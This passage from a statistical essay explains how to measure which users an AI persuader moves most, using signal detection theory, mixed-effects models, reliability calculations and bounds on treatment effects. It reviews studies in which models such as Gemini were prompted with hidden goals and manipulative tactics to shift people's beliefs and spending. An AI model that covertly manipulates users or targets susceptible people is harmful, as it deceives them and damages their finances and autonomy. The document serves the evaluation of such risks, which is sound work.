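| Sofia | 3 | 1 | 8 | **4** |
| Tom | −1 | 9 | 4 | **4** |
| Una | 1 | −1 | 6 | **2** |
| Column mean | **4** | **5** | **9** | **6** |

Ravi is lamb-like, because every persuader moves him a long way. The urgency prompt is wolf-like, because it has a high column mean. (In the table of voices, lambs were columns, since each column there stood for the person being imitated.)

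Row and column means don't account for everything. The effect of persuader $p$ on user $i$ has four parts:

$$\tau_{ip} = \mu + a_i + b_p + m_{ip}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_i$ is the user's row mean minus $\mu$, $b_p$ is the persuader's column mean minus $\mu$, and $m_{ip}$ is the remainder. For Tom and flattery, the first three parts give 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 points. The actual effect is 9, so $m_{ip}$ is 6 points, the part of the effect specific to Tom paired with flattery. Sofia has the same row mean as Tom, but flattery moves her only 1 point.

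Each part of the variation calls for a different response. If most of it is between persuaders (columns), a developer can drop the prompt or train the tactic out of the model. If most of it is between users (rows), the same people need protection from every persuader. If most of it comes from the fit between user and persuader, ranking the models or the users separately will not find the dangerous combinations. Persuasion researchers have mostly studied differences between persuaders, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they looked for exceptional human persuaders.

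This table has no genuine scores, because no persuader belongs to a user in the way that a voice model belongs to a speaker. Without genuine scores, the analysis can't identify goats. When some of the persuader's advice is true, users' responses to that advice can serve as the genuine scores.

### True and false advice

Suppose an assistant advises people on factual questions, and the experimenter makes its advice true in half the trials and false in the rest. When a user rejects true advice, that is a miss, like a bank's system turning away the real customer, and when a user accepts false advice, that is a false alarm, like the system letting in an impostor.

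A speaker verification system usually applies one threshold to everybody, but when a model gives advice, the user decides whether to accept it, and each user has their own threshold. Two people can therefore accept the same amount of false advice for different reasons.

Signal detection theory separates these reasons, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who receive recommendations from an AI system. The theory assumes that each piece of advice leaves the user with an impression of how credible it is. True advice seems more credible on average, but the impressions overlap, and the user accepts whatever exceeds their threshold. Discrimination, written $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions of true and false advice, in standard deviations. Response bias, written $c$, is how far the threshold lies above or below the midpoint between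 them. If $H$ is the share of true advice that a user accepts and $F$ the share of false advice, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For example, $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.98) = 2.05$. A negative $c$ means that the user tends to accept advice whatever its quality.

Here are four invented users:

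| User | True advice accepted | False advice accepted | Correct decisions | $d'$ | $c$ | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 84% | 16% | 84% | 1.99 | 0 | Dove |
| Leo | 98% | 50% | 74% | 2.05 | −1.03 | Chameleon |
| Nina | 50% | 2% | 74% | 2.05 | 1.03 | Phantom |
| Omar | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | Worm |

Leo and Omar both accept half of the false advice, so an experiment that used only false advice would find them equally easy to deceive. But Leo can tell true from false about as well as Maya can. He is just too willing to believe. If a warning moved his threshold to the neutral point, he would accept about 15% of false advice and still accept 85% of true advice. The same warning would do nothing for Omar's accuracy, because he would reject more true advice along with the false. (A user who accepted literally everything would also be right half the time, like Omar, and nobody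 could tell from the data whether they were able to discriminate.)

Another problem is that people with the same accuracy can make opposite errors, as Leo and Nina do. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations of decision-support tools can miss this because they usually measure accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, and neither measure shows whether a design has shifted the user's threshold. In that study, subject expertise did not protect people from the shift.

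The last column uses Yager and Dunstone's categories, with acceptance of true advice replacing the genuine score and acceptance of false advice replacing the impostor score. Chameleons and phantoms differ in response bias, while doves and worms differ in discrimination. The labels are still relative, so Omar is a worm only because the other three do better. *On Hunting Animals of the Biometric Menagerie for Online Signature* (Houmani and Garcia-Salicetti, 2016) quotes Yager and Dunstone's caution that "a person cannot be labeled an animal independent of a specific algorithm". The labels here similarly depend on the persuader, so Omar is a worm for this assistant and these questions, but perhaps not for others.

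Real users seem to be more sceptical than Leo, at least when the advice is a bare recommendation. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's own answer differed from the AI's, they switched to correct advice in 34% of cases and to incorrect advice in 20%. Those rates give a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of about 0.63, which means weak discrimination and a reluctance to take advice. The rates pool everyone, so a mixture of users like Leo, Nina and Omar could produce them. Berger and colleagues also compared people who were good and bad at the task without help, and found no systematic difference in how the two groups used advice.

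Research on lie detection has used a table of this kind for years. Its rows are "judges", who decide whether someone is lying, and its columns are "senders", who lie or tell the truth. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the four usual measures. Judge ability is the percentage of senders a judge gets right, and judge credulity is the percentage the judge believes. Sender detectability is the percentage of judges who are right about a sender, and sender credibility is the percentage who believe the sender, which makes it a measure of wolves. Credulity corresponds roughly to response bias. Ability corresponds less neatly to discrimination, because percentage correct also depends on bias. For example, Maya scores 84% and Leo 74%, although their $d'$ is almost the same. Law and colleagues found that the outcome depended more on the sender than on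 the judge, as an earlier meta-analysis had also found.

### Where the analogy may break

Scoring a voice recording doesn't change it, but a conversation can change a person, so the next persuader may meet someone with different opinions, including about chatbots. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learned to rely less on a bad adviser, but only if they received feedback on its accuracy. An experimenter can limit these effects by using a new topic for each trial, randomising the order and withholding feedback until the end. These measures only partly solve the problem. People change their minds more easily on some topics than others, which adds another source of variation, and the experimenter still has to assume that any carry-over between trials is small.

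Many of the most important questions, such as whether to support a tax or prefer a risky investment, have no true answer because they depend partly on a person's values. An experimenter can compute row and column means without a true answer, but not $d'$ or the four categories, so the full biometric scheme applies only to factual claims unless something else replaces the truth of the advice. For opinions, the experimenter could use the quality of the arguments instead, and test whether a user moves further in response to sound arguments than to manipulative ones. Somebody would then have to grade the arguments, and experts may disagree.

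Persuaders also adapt to the person in front of them. In the 1998 tests, nobody was trying to imitate anybody. Signature researchers do study deliberate impostors: in the database that Houmani and Garcia-Salicetti used, five people each forged every signer's signature five times. But a forger gets no reply from the victim, whereas a chatbot reads each answer and adjusts, so two users of the same model never meet quite the same persuader. One solution is to define the column as the model plus its prompt, with its adaptability included. That measures what the system does to each user in practice, although a high row mean may then reflect a model that tried harder with that user. The alternative is to show everyone identical messages, which isolates susceptibility but is less realistic. An experimenter who can afford both can compare them. (Models that learn to single out certain users raise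 a separate problem, which comes later.)

The last difference is that a voice score is an observation, while an effect is a comparison with something that did not happen. Even in an advice experiment, a final answer that matches the advice is not evidence of influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts someone as over-reliant if they start with the right answer and switch after wrong advice, and notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer already agrees with the advice. Only trials where the first answer disagrees with the advice are informative. On questions with two options, this means that users were initially right in every informative trial with false advice and initially wrong in every one with true advice. People are probably more confident when they are right, so they may seem to detect false advice when they just knew the answer. Comparing trials with similar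 initial confidence reduces this problem.

Like other persuasion experiments, advice experiments need control trials, in which users get no advice. These trials make the comparison valid, but estimating the effect on each user takes many more of them than estimating the average effect.

### A worked case: the Google DeepMind study

The study of harmful manipulation by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind is among the largest of its kind, and is a good test of how much researchers can learn about individuals from a standard design. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. The model was Gemini 3 Pro, and Google reported some of the results when it released the model in 2025.

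Participants first gave a rating from 0 to 100. Depending on the domain, they rated their support for a policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or stated a preference between two fictitious food supplements. The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of three conditions:

- **Explicit prompt:** a chat with the model, whose instructions were to push the participant in a particular direction by using specific manipulative tactics.
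- **Goal-only prompt:** a chat with the model, whose instructions gave it the same kind of hidden goal but told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.
- **Cards:** no chat. The participant turned over cards with short arguments that favoured one side.

Chats lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave a second rating and had two opportunities to act. In the policy experiments, for example, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3. The researchers explained afterwards that the petitions, funds and charities were invented.

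Akbulut and colleagues turned the ratings into two yes-or-no outcomes. A belief "flipped" if the participant started on the other side from the persuader and crossed the midpoint. A belief was "strengthened" if the participant started neutral or on the persuader's side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. These outcomes are easy to report but discard the size of each shift. A participant who moves from 49 to 51 counts as flipped, but one who moves from 5 to 45 does not.

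The main results are odds ratios, which compare each prompt with the cards and pool the three countries. In finance, 327 people flipped with the explicit prompt and 175 didn't, so the odds were 327 to 175. The odds with the cards were 153 to 282. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The share of people who flipped rose by a smaller factor, from 35% with the cards to 65% with the explicit prompt. Each cell below gives the odds ratio for the explicit prompt and then for the goal-only prompt, with statistically significant differences from the cards in bold.

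| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | **1.46** / **1.39** | **4.76** / **3.53** | 1.04 / **0.73** |
| Flipped belief | **2.10** / **1.83** | **3.44** / **3.05** | **1.42** / 0.79 |
| Agreed to act (petition or advice) | **1.34** / **1.25** | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | **1.52** / **1.38** | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The control accounts for much of why the model looks far more dangerous in finance than in health. With the explicit prompt, 49% of eligible participants strengthened their belief in finance and 59% did in health. With the control cards, 17% did in finance and 58% did in health, where the researchers had presented the cards as reviews from a focus group. The odds ratios therefore compare the model's persuasiveness with that of a particular set of slanted cards. An evaluator who wants to measure the model's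 effect compared with no persuasion needs a neutral control.

In the user-by-persuader table, the two prompts and the cards are columns, and the study compares column means. In the policy experiments, another language model, acting as judge, found manipulative cues in 30.3% of responses under the explicit prompt and 8.8% under the goal-only prompt. Yet the two prompts did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. The judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on difficult ones, so the exact percentages are uncertain, although the gap between the prompts is large.

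Similar column means can still hide differences in fit. A guilt trip might persuade some participants and put off others, leaving the average unchanged. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, and attacks on an out-group with more, which hints at such differences. But these are correlations across conversations, and the model may have used guilt more with people who were already resisting. The model's behaviour seems to depend on whom it is talking to. When language models played the participants, cue rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%, which the researchers attribute to differences in how real and simulated participants behave.

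The study also found that participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas UK and US participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that results from one place may not generalise to another. However, these comparisons are weaker evidence of differences in susceptibility than they appear, because they combine all three conditions, including the cards. Suppose 30% of people in one country sign a petition after the cards and 40% after the chat, while in another country the figures are 50% and 60%. The signing rates differ by 20 points, but the chat adds 10 points in both. Participants in India were more likely to commit to action in policy and health even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs, which may reflect a greater willingness to act rather than a greater response to the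 model. The materials also differed, with separate policies for each country and different projected returns for the Indian funds.

The same data allow a better comparison. Random assignment makes the three conditions comparable within each country as well as overall, so an analyst can calculate the effect of the chat in India and in the UK, then test whether the two effects differ. The same method works for any group that the researchers can define before the conversation. The study also measured AI literacy, attitudes to AI and financial knowledge, but only after the chat, which could have influenced some of the answers.

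No such analysis can recover user-level effects, because each participant fills only one of the three cells in their row. The row mean is therefore just that one result. If a participant changes their mind after the explicit prompt, they may be highly susceptible, the prompt may work on everyone, that tactic may work especially well on them, or they may have been about to change their mind anyway.

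In the finance experiment, 65% of the people who started on the other side from the persuader flipped after a chat with the explicitly prompted model, and 35% flipped after the cards. If everyone who would flip after the cards would also flip after the chat, the chat made the difference for 30% of people in this group. If the cards and the chat persuade almost entirely different people, the chat made the difference for nearly 65%, and another 35% would have flipped only with the cards. The data fit both possibilities equally well. They also don't show which people are susceptible, or whether those who flipped would do so again with a different fund. To find out, researchers would have to give everyone several decisions, some after a chat and some after a control, so that each participant's row has more than one cell filled in.

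## Estimating user-level effects from repeated trials

Suppose each participant in a persuasion experiment completes eight trials, each about a different policy. Software picks four of the policies at random for a persuasive chat and assigns a neutral chat to the other four. The outcome of a trial is how many points the participant's rating moves in the persuader's direction. (For a control trial, that means the direction in which the persuader would have argued.)

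Vera, an invented participant, changed her policy ratings by 38, −12, 25 and 9 points after the persuasive chats and by 24, −18, 11 and −9 points after the neutral ones. The averages are 15 and 2, so the raw estimate of her user-level effect is 13 points. But her ratings moved by as much as 24 points even after neutral chats, so the estimate could easily have been 0 or 26 if the chats had covered eight different policies.

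### The mixed-effects model

Researchers usually analyse data of this kind with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the average effect and the differences between people together. For participant $i$ in trial $t$,

$$Y_{it} = \alpha + u_i + (\bar{\tau} + a_i)\,T_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The outcome is the average level, plus the person's deviation from that level, plus the treatment times the sum of the average effect and the person's deviation from it, plus noise.

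The treatment $T_{it}$ is 1 for a persuasive chat and 0 for a neutral one. Without persuasion, ratings drift by $\alpha$ on average, and $u_i$ is person $i$'s deviation from that average. The average effect of persuasion is $\bar{\tau}$, and $a_i is person $i$'s deviation from it, so the user-level effect is $\tau_i = \bar{\tau} + a_i$. The noise $\varepsilon_{it}$ covers everything else that varies from trial to trial, such as how much the person already knew about the policy or whether a phone call interrupted them.

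The model treats the deviations $a_i$ as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma_\tau$, which is the spread of user-level effects. The analyst can estimate this spread without an accurate figure for any one person. To do so, the analyst first estimates the size of the noise, $\sigma_\varepsilon$, from how much each person's outcomes vary between trials of the same kind. If the noise is 20 points, raw estimates from eight trials would have a standard deviation of 14.1 points even if the persuader affected everyone equally. If the observed standard deviation is 15 points, real differences account for the excess, and the spread is √(15² − 14.1²), or about 5 points. Software uses the same logic but fits all the quantities jointly.

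Repeated measurements help estimate user-level effects only if the treatment varies within each person. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The mixed-effects models included a separate level for each participant and, where possible, a separate trend across the sessions. But each participant's treatment $T$ stayed the same throughout: a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had read the participant's survey answers, or one that did neither. No analysis of these data could therefore distinguish a person who responds strongly to personalisation from one who would have given high ratings anyway.

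### Why the model pulls estimates towards the mean

Vera's raw estimate is 13 points. Suppose the average effect is 4 points and the spread is 5. She may be unusually susceptible, or the noise may have happened to favour the persuader. The noise in a raw estimate (14 points) is nearly three times the spread, so luck is the likelier explanation for most of the gap between 13 and 4. The model therefore moves her estimate most of the way back to the average:

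$$\hat{\tau}_i = \bar{\tau} + R\,(\text{raw estimate}_i - \bar{\tau})$$

$R$ is the reliability, the share of the variation in raw estimates that reflects real differences between people. Here it is one ninth, so Vera's new estimate is 4 + 9/9 = 5 points. This adjustment, called shrinkage, makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can't supply missing information. Before the experiment, the best guess about Vera would have been 4 points, give or take 5. After eight trials, it is 5 points, give or take 4.7.

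How far the estimates shrink depends on the data. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, applied a model of this type to laboratory tests of attention. In the colour Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. In the arrow flanker task, they report the direction of one arrow and ignore its neighbours. The size of the interference differed a lot between people in the Stroop task, and the model changed those estimates little. In the flanker task, trial noise could account for all the observed differences, so the model gave everyone almost the same estimate. People may still have differed in how distractible they were, but the data contained little evidence of it.

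Shrinkage can also hide the strongly affected users an evaluator is looking for. Model B moves 50 of 1,000 users by 80 points and does not affect the rest. After eight trials each, the raw estimates for those 50 users would cluster around 80, far higher than noise alone would produce, and a plot would show them clearly. But the spread for model B is 17.4 points, which gives a reliability of 0.60. A mixed-effects model that assumes a normal distribution would therefore pull a raw estimate of 80 down to 50. An analyst should plot the raw estimates too, and try models that allow for an unaffected majority and a strongly affected minority.

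### How many trials a reliable estimate takes

The formula for reliability follows from the design. Of a participant's $n$ trials, half are persuasive and half are controls. Averaging $n/2$ trials reduces the noise variance from $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ to $2\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n$. The raw estimate is the difference between two such averages. The person's own level, $u_i$, is in both and cancels out, but the noise variances add up to $4\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n$. True effects contribute a further $\sigma_\tau^2$ to the differences between people, so the share that is real is

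$$R = \frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau^2 + 4\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n}$$

*A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (Zajdler and Schnuerch, 2026) gives the same formula but counts trials per condition. With a spread of 5 points, noise of 20 points and eight trials, the formula gives 25 / (25 + 200) = 0.11. The table shows other cases with the same noise.

| Spread | 8 trials | 64 trials | 256 trials | Trials needed for 0.8 |
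|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 256 |
| 10 points | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 64 |
| 20 points | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 16 |

Doubling the spread or halving the noise cuts the number of trials needed by a factor of four. An evaluator can't choose the spread, but can reduce the noise by asking several questions about each topic instead of one, or by choosing topics on which people are about equally easy to move.

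If each trial took 14 minutes, like the typical persuasive conversation in the first debater experiment, 256 trials would take each participant about 60 hours, and 64 would take about 15. Participants would also learn what the experiment was about long before the end. These are good reasons why most evaluators test each person once and need other methods to find vulnerable groups. Trials with short written messages take much less time, but results for one-line messages may not hold for conversations.

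The number of trials depends on the ratio of spread to noise, which is 0.25 in the first row of the table and 0.5 in the second. In psychology, this ratio varies widely. Rouder and colleagues collected 24 datasets on attention and found that the noise was typically about eight times the spread, a ratio of about 0.125. At that ratio, a reliability of 0.8 takes 1,024 trials. Tasks like these produce an average effect every time but are poor at telling people apart. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* explains that psychologists call this combination the reliability paradox.

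The truth effect, the tendency to find a claim more believable if one has encountered it before, is closer to persuasion. In a typical experiment, participants read some statements, do something else for a while, and then rate the truth of a list in which half the statements are repeats. Zajdler and Schnuerch reanalysed 32 such studies and found ratios from 0.03 to 0.81, with a median of 0.41. At the median ratio, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 95 trials, which is practical when each trial is one statement.

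The ratio varied between these studies mostly because the spread between people varied, while the noise hardly changed. The median ratio was 0.46 in samples of the general population and 0.22 among students, who are presumably more alike. It was also higher for obscure trivia than for familiar facts. One experiment changed only the task participants did when they first read the statements. The ratio was 0.61 when they sorted the statements into categories, but judging whether the statements were true almost eliminated the differences between people, and the ratio fell to 0.04. The standard persuasion experiment also asks for a judgement at the start. Whether this reduces the differences between people in persuasion is unknown, but an evaluator could find out by omitting that judgement for a random half of participants.

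Reliability is therefore a property of a set of scores from a particular population, not a fixed property of the test, as *Qualitative Individual Differences are Useful, but Reliability Should be Assessed* points out. A manipulation test that reliably ranks people in a broad national sample may not reliably rank a group of similar people, such as university students, even with the same questions and model.

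### Estimating the spread without identifying anyone

Eight trials are too few to estimate the effect on Vera precisely, but eight trials from each of 5,000 people are enough to estimate how much the effect varies between people. If everyone responded alike, the variance of the raw estimates would be 200. If the effect had a spread of 5 points, the variance would be 225. With 5,000 people, that difference is much larger than sampling error, and a 95% confidence interval for the spread would run from about 4 to 6 points. With 1,000 people, it would run from about 2 to 7.

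The same data are a poor guide to which people are most at risk. Suppose an evaluator flags the 250 participants (5%) with the highest raw estimates. If the true effects are normally distributed, only about 39 of them would be among the 250 whom the persuader really affects most. Picking names at random would find 12 or 13. Recruiting more participants doesn't improve this proportion, because each person's estimate stays just as noisy. Running more trials per person does improve it, but even at a reliability of 0.8, just over 60% of the flagged people would truly be in the top 5%.

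In *The truth revisited*, Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020) reanalysed eight datasets on the truth effect, the tendency to believe statements more when they are repeated. The data covered 1,105 people, with an average of 35 judgements each. They compared four models, in which repetition had no effect on anyone, the same effect on everyone, effects that varied but were always positive, or effects that could be positive or negative. In five of the eight datasets, the evidence favoured true negative effects, which means that some people reliably trusted repeated statements less.

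Zajdler and Schnuerch, one of whom led the earlier study, now cite newer analyses that contradict that conclusion. In these analyses, people show either a positive effect or none. None of the four original models allowed for a group with no effect alongside a group with a positive one. A normal distribution fitted to both groups may well extend below zero even if no one's true effect is negative. An evaluator can therefore correctly find that people differ but misdescribe the differences.

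If nobody's true effect is negative and the effects are roughly normally distributed, a small average implies a small spread, as Rouder and colleagues note. They put the upper limit on the spread at about 25 milliseconds for an average effect of 60 milliseconds. For an average persuasive effect of 4 points, the same proportion limits the spread to less than 2 points, and a reliability of 0.8 would take more than 2,000 trials. A spread of 5 points with an average of 4 is therefore possible only if the persuader backfires on some people or the effects are lopsided, with many people near zero and a few far above. Manipulation researchers should care most about the lopsided case, but the standard mixed-effects model is not designed for it.

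### How noise invents vulnerable users

Suppose the persuader moves every user by exactly 4 points. With eight trials and noise of 20 points, the raw estimates still have a standard deviation of 14.1. The top 5% of a normal distribution average 2.06 standard deviations above its mean, which here is about 29 points. The evaluator would therefore find a "vulnerable group" that the persuader seems to move by 33 points and a "resistant group" that it seems to move by 25 points in the wrong direction. About 39% of users would appear to react against the persuader. *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (2020) explains, for a different kind of experiment, that when people share one true effect, trial-by-trial error produces all the observed differences.

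If users' true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, the top 5% of raw estimates would average 31 points above the mean, only slightly more than the 29 expected from noise alone. Raw estimates are therefore unsuitable for calculating a tail mean. With an average effect of 4 points, they would give 35 points, when the true figure is 14. Shrunken estimates would give about 7, which is too low. The fitted distribution gives the right answer, 4 + 2.06 × 5 = 14, but only if the true effects are normally distributed. Model B's are not, and the same calculation gives 40 points, half its real tail mean of 80.

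Three checks can protect an evaluator against false discoveries.

**Split-half checks.** The analyst splits each participant's trials into two halves, such as odd- and even-numbered trials, each containing both persuasive and control trials. If people really differ, those with high estimates in one half should tend to have high estimates in the other. The correlation between the halves, $r$, understates the reliability of the full test because each half has only half the trials. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this by estimating the full test's reliability as $2r/(1+r)$. A simpler check is to pick the vulnerable group using one half and estimate the effect on that group using the other. If everyone is alike, the group's second estimate will be about average.

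People can differ even when split-half reliability is low. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) reports a simulation of 176 participants who differed from one another, with noise set to match a real experiment's split-half reliability of 0.22. The analysis recovered those differences poorly.

Measuring whether differences between users last requires retests on another day, because both halves of a session share the participant's mood, tiredness and attention. Someone who is exhausted during a session might be highly persuadable in both halves but about as persuadable as average a week later. Suppose the spread between users on any one day is 10 points, and half the variance is specific to the day. With 64 trials per session, the reliability within a session is 0.8, but the correlation between sessions on different days would be only 0.4. Adding trials to each session could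 not raise that correlation above 0.5.

Retests have had mixed results. Zajdler and Schnuerch know of only one direct retest of the truth effect, which found little or no correlation between measurements a week apart. They suspect that 20 trials per condition were too few. But at the median ratio in their review, 20 trials per condition would give a reliability of about 0.63, so noise alone could explain the result only if that experiment was much less reliable than is typical. Individual differences in the truth effect may also fade. In one study they reanalysed, the spread of the effect among the same participants fell from 0.29 immediately after reading to 0.04 a week later and 0.02 after a month, on a scale from −1 to 1.

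For tests of attention and self-control, *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* found moderate retest reliability at best with conventional methods. Reliability was good to excellent for most measures when the researchers used a hierarchical model, which separates trial noise from true differences between people. But people's results on one task barely correlated with their results on another. If persuasion works the same way, a user could be consistently susceptible to one tactic and about average for the others. Correlations corrected for trial noise can also be far from the true value. In simulations by Rouder and colleagues with 200 people, 200 trials per task and a true correlation of 0.2 between tasks, a hierarchical model gave estimates from −0.29 to 0.58.

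**Permutation tests.** These show how large the differences between people would look if there were none:

1. Calculate the raw estimate for each participant and the standard deviation of these estimates.
2. Subtract the average effect from the outcome of every persuasive trial. If the persuader affects everyone equally, persuasive and control trials are now interchangeable.
3. Within each participant's data, shuffle the labels "persuasive" and "control" at random, and recalculate the standard deviation.
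4. Repeat the shuffle several thousand times, and count how often the result is at least as large as the original.

In the example with 5,000 people and a spread of 5 points, the shuffled results would cluster near 14 and almost none would reach the observed 15. The test doesn't assume normal distributions. To test directly for an unusually affected group, the analyst can replace the standard deviation with the average of the top 5% of estimates. But neither a permutation test nor a split-half check can show whether the differences last if the data come from a single day.

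### Kaptein and Eckles's experiments on influence strategies

Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, used repeated trials to study how individuals respond to influence attempts. In the first of two experiments, 179 people rated books shown with or without a short message. The messages used three influence strategies familiar from advertising: authority, consensus and scarcity. Vermeer (2012), in *Pitching The Perfect Product Is Not Enough*, a blog post about the research, gives "recommended by experts", "world-renowned bestseller" and "limited supply only" as typical phrases. Because each person saw several books under each condition, Kaptein and Eckles could estimate the effect of each strategy on each participant.

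The estimated effects differed greatly between people, and strategies that worked on average had negative estimates for many of them. The consensus message, which told participants how popular a book was, had a negative estimated effect for 41.3% of them and a significantly negative one for 12.8%, so it may make some people like a book less.

The 41.3% is weak evidence on its own because it is close to the 39% that noise produces in the invented example, where the persuader moves everyone in the same direction. The 12.8% is harder to attribute to noise. If the consensus message had no negative effect on anyone, a two-sided test at the 5% level should wrongly find a significant negative effect for at most 2.5% of people, which is four or five of the 179. Kaptein and Eckles found 23. The history of the truth effect is a reason for some caution about exact proportions, but only a serious flaw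 in the noise estimates would reduce 23 people to five.

The second experiment tested whether the differences last. Seventy people took part in three sessions a week apart, and large individual differences appeared again. Kaptein and Eckles concluded that temporary states, such as a mood that suits a particular strategy, could not explain them. This supports the premise that differences between people are stable, at least over two weeks and for messages of this kind. The first experiment's figures are best treated as upper bounds on lasting differences, because in a single session any effect specific to that day counts as a difference between people.

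However, the second experiment had no control message. Every book came with a persuasive strategy, so the data only show how people responded to the strategies relative to each other. In the earlier user-by-persuader table, every persuader moves Ravi 10 points further than Sofia, but the gaps between persuaders are the same for both. Without a control, an analyst would conclude that Ravi and Sofia respond identically and that Ravi gives higher ratings overall. The experiment could therefore detect people like Tom, who respond especially well to flattery, but not people who are easily persuaded by every strategy. The stable differences that Kaptein and Eckles found are differences in fit between person and strategy, and a general susceptibility to influence remains unproven.

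Personality scales such as need for cognition, which measures how much people enjoy thinking hard, explained only a small part of the variation in responses. Noise in the estimates of individual effects may be part of the reason. If those estimates have a reliability of 0.11, a true correlation of 0.6 with a perfectly measured trait shrinks to 0.2, and a larger sample only makes that biased figure more precise. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a questionnaire can identify susceptible people. Experiments with AI persuaders have since tested many more trait scales.

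The outcome was also harmless, since people lose nothing by rating a book a little higher because it is a bestseller. The people who respond most to a slogan may not be those who would hand over their savings after an hour of conversation. Experimenters cannot ethically run dozens of trials with a severe outcome on the same person, so repeated-trial evidence will always come mainly from low-stakes choices.

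Kaptein and Eckles concluded from their findings that marketers should adapt their strategies to the individual. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* describes three field deployments of systems that do this with "persuasion profiles". The systems can build these profiles from questionnaires or from users' past responses. A system in daily use collects such responses without extra effort, and can accumulate far more trials per person than a manipulation test could.

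## Finding vulnerable groups when each person is tested once

Most manipulation tests record only one outcome per participant, which isn't enough to estimate anyone's user-level effect. Evaluators can still use the data to put bounds on how many people the persuader affected. If they measured participants' traits beforehand, they can also look for groups with unusually large average effects.

### Limits on how many people a persuader moves

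Suppose 20% of participants take an overpriced loan after a neutral chat, and 30% take it after talking to the model. If a share $c$ of people would take the loan in both cases, the model moved 30% − $c$ of people towards the loan and 20% − $c$ away from it. Only 20% take the loan after the neutral chat, so $c$ is between 0% and 20%. The model therefore moved between 10% and 30% of people towards the loan and between 0% and 20% away from it.

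In general, if a share $p_0$ choose the bad option after the control and $p_1$ after the persuasive chat, then

$$\max(p_1 - p_0,\ 0) \;\le\; \text{share moved towards it} \;\le\; \min(p_1,\ 1 - p_0)$$

The term $1 - p_0$ matters when the bad option is popular, because the model can only persuade people who would otherwise have refused it.

A larger sample doesn't narrow these limits. *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* (Fan and Park, 2009) explains that one group shows how outcomes vary with the treatment and the other shows how they vary without it. Neither group shows how the two outcomes are related in the same person. The range of 30% to 65% in the Google DeepMind finance experiment arose in the same way.

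*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured how often people chose a sponsored product after chatting with one of five models. When the persuasion was subtle, the rate ranged from 28.7% to 50.6% across models, compared with 20% for random choice. If people would have chosen sponsored products 20% of the time without persuasion, the least persuasive model moved between 8.7% and 28.7% of people towards those products, and the most persuasive moved between 30.6% and 50.6%. But shoppers don't choose at random, so a group that saw the same products without persuasion would be a better baseline than chance.

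Traits measured before the conversation can narrow the limits. The analyst calculates the limits separately for each group of similar people, then averages them, weighting by group size. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that this gives the narrowest range the data allow. Here are two invented ways of dividing the loan participants, both consistent with an overall rise from 20% to 30%.

| Information about participants | Moved towards the loan | Moved away from it |
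|---|---|---|
| None | 10% to 30% | 0% to 20% |
| Half trust AI (10% rises to 40%), half distrust it (30% falls to 20%) | 15% to 30% | 5% to 20% |
| A quarter have had such a loan before (80% rises to 90%), the rest have not (0% rises to 10%) | 10% to 12.5% | 0% to 2.5% |

Grouping people by trust in AI raises the lower limits. Among those who distrust AI, fewer take the loan after the persuasive chat than after the neutral one, so the model must have put some of them off. Grouping people by past borrowing lowers the upper limits because past borrowing predicts what people would do anyway. Nobody without a previous loan takes one after the neutral chat, so the model must have persuaded everyone in that group who takes one after the persuasive chat.

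Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on job counselling to study a hypothetical switch from privately run to publicly run counselling. On average, the switch would have slightly raised the chance of finding work within six months. Without data on people's traits, the lower limit on the share of people harmed was zero. With those data it was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so the switch would have harmed somebody. The method can't identify those people. Kallus suggests starting with those whose traits predict a negative effect, but some people in that group may be unharmed and some outside it may be harmed.

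Similar limits exist for ratings on a scale. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov posed the underlying problem, which Makarov solved in 1981, and Fan and Park adapted the solution to experiments. Write $F_1(y)$ for the share of people who end at or below $y$ after the persuasive chat, and $F_0(y)$ for the share after the control. Then for any cut-off $y$ and any size of effect $\delta$,

$$\text{share moved by more than } \delta \;\ge\; F_0(y - \delta) - F_1(y)$$

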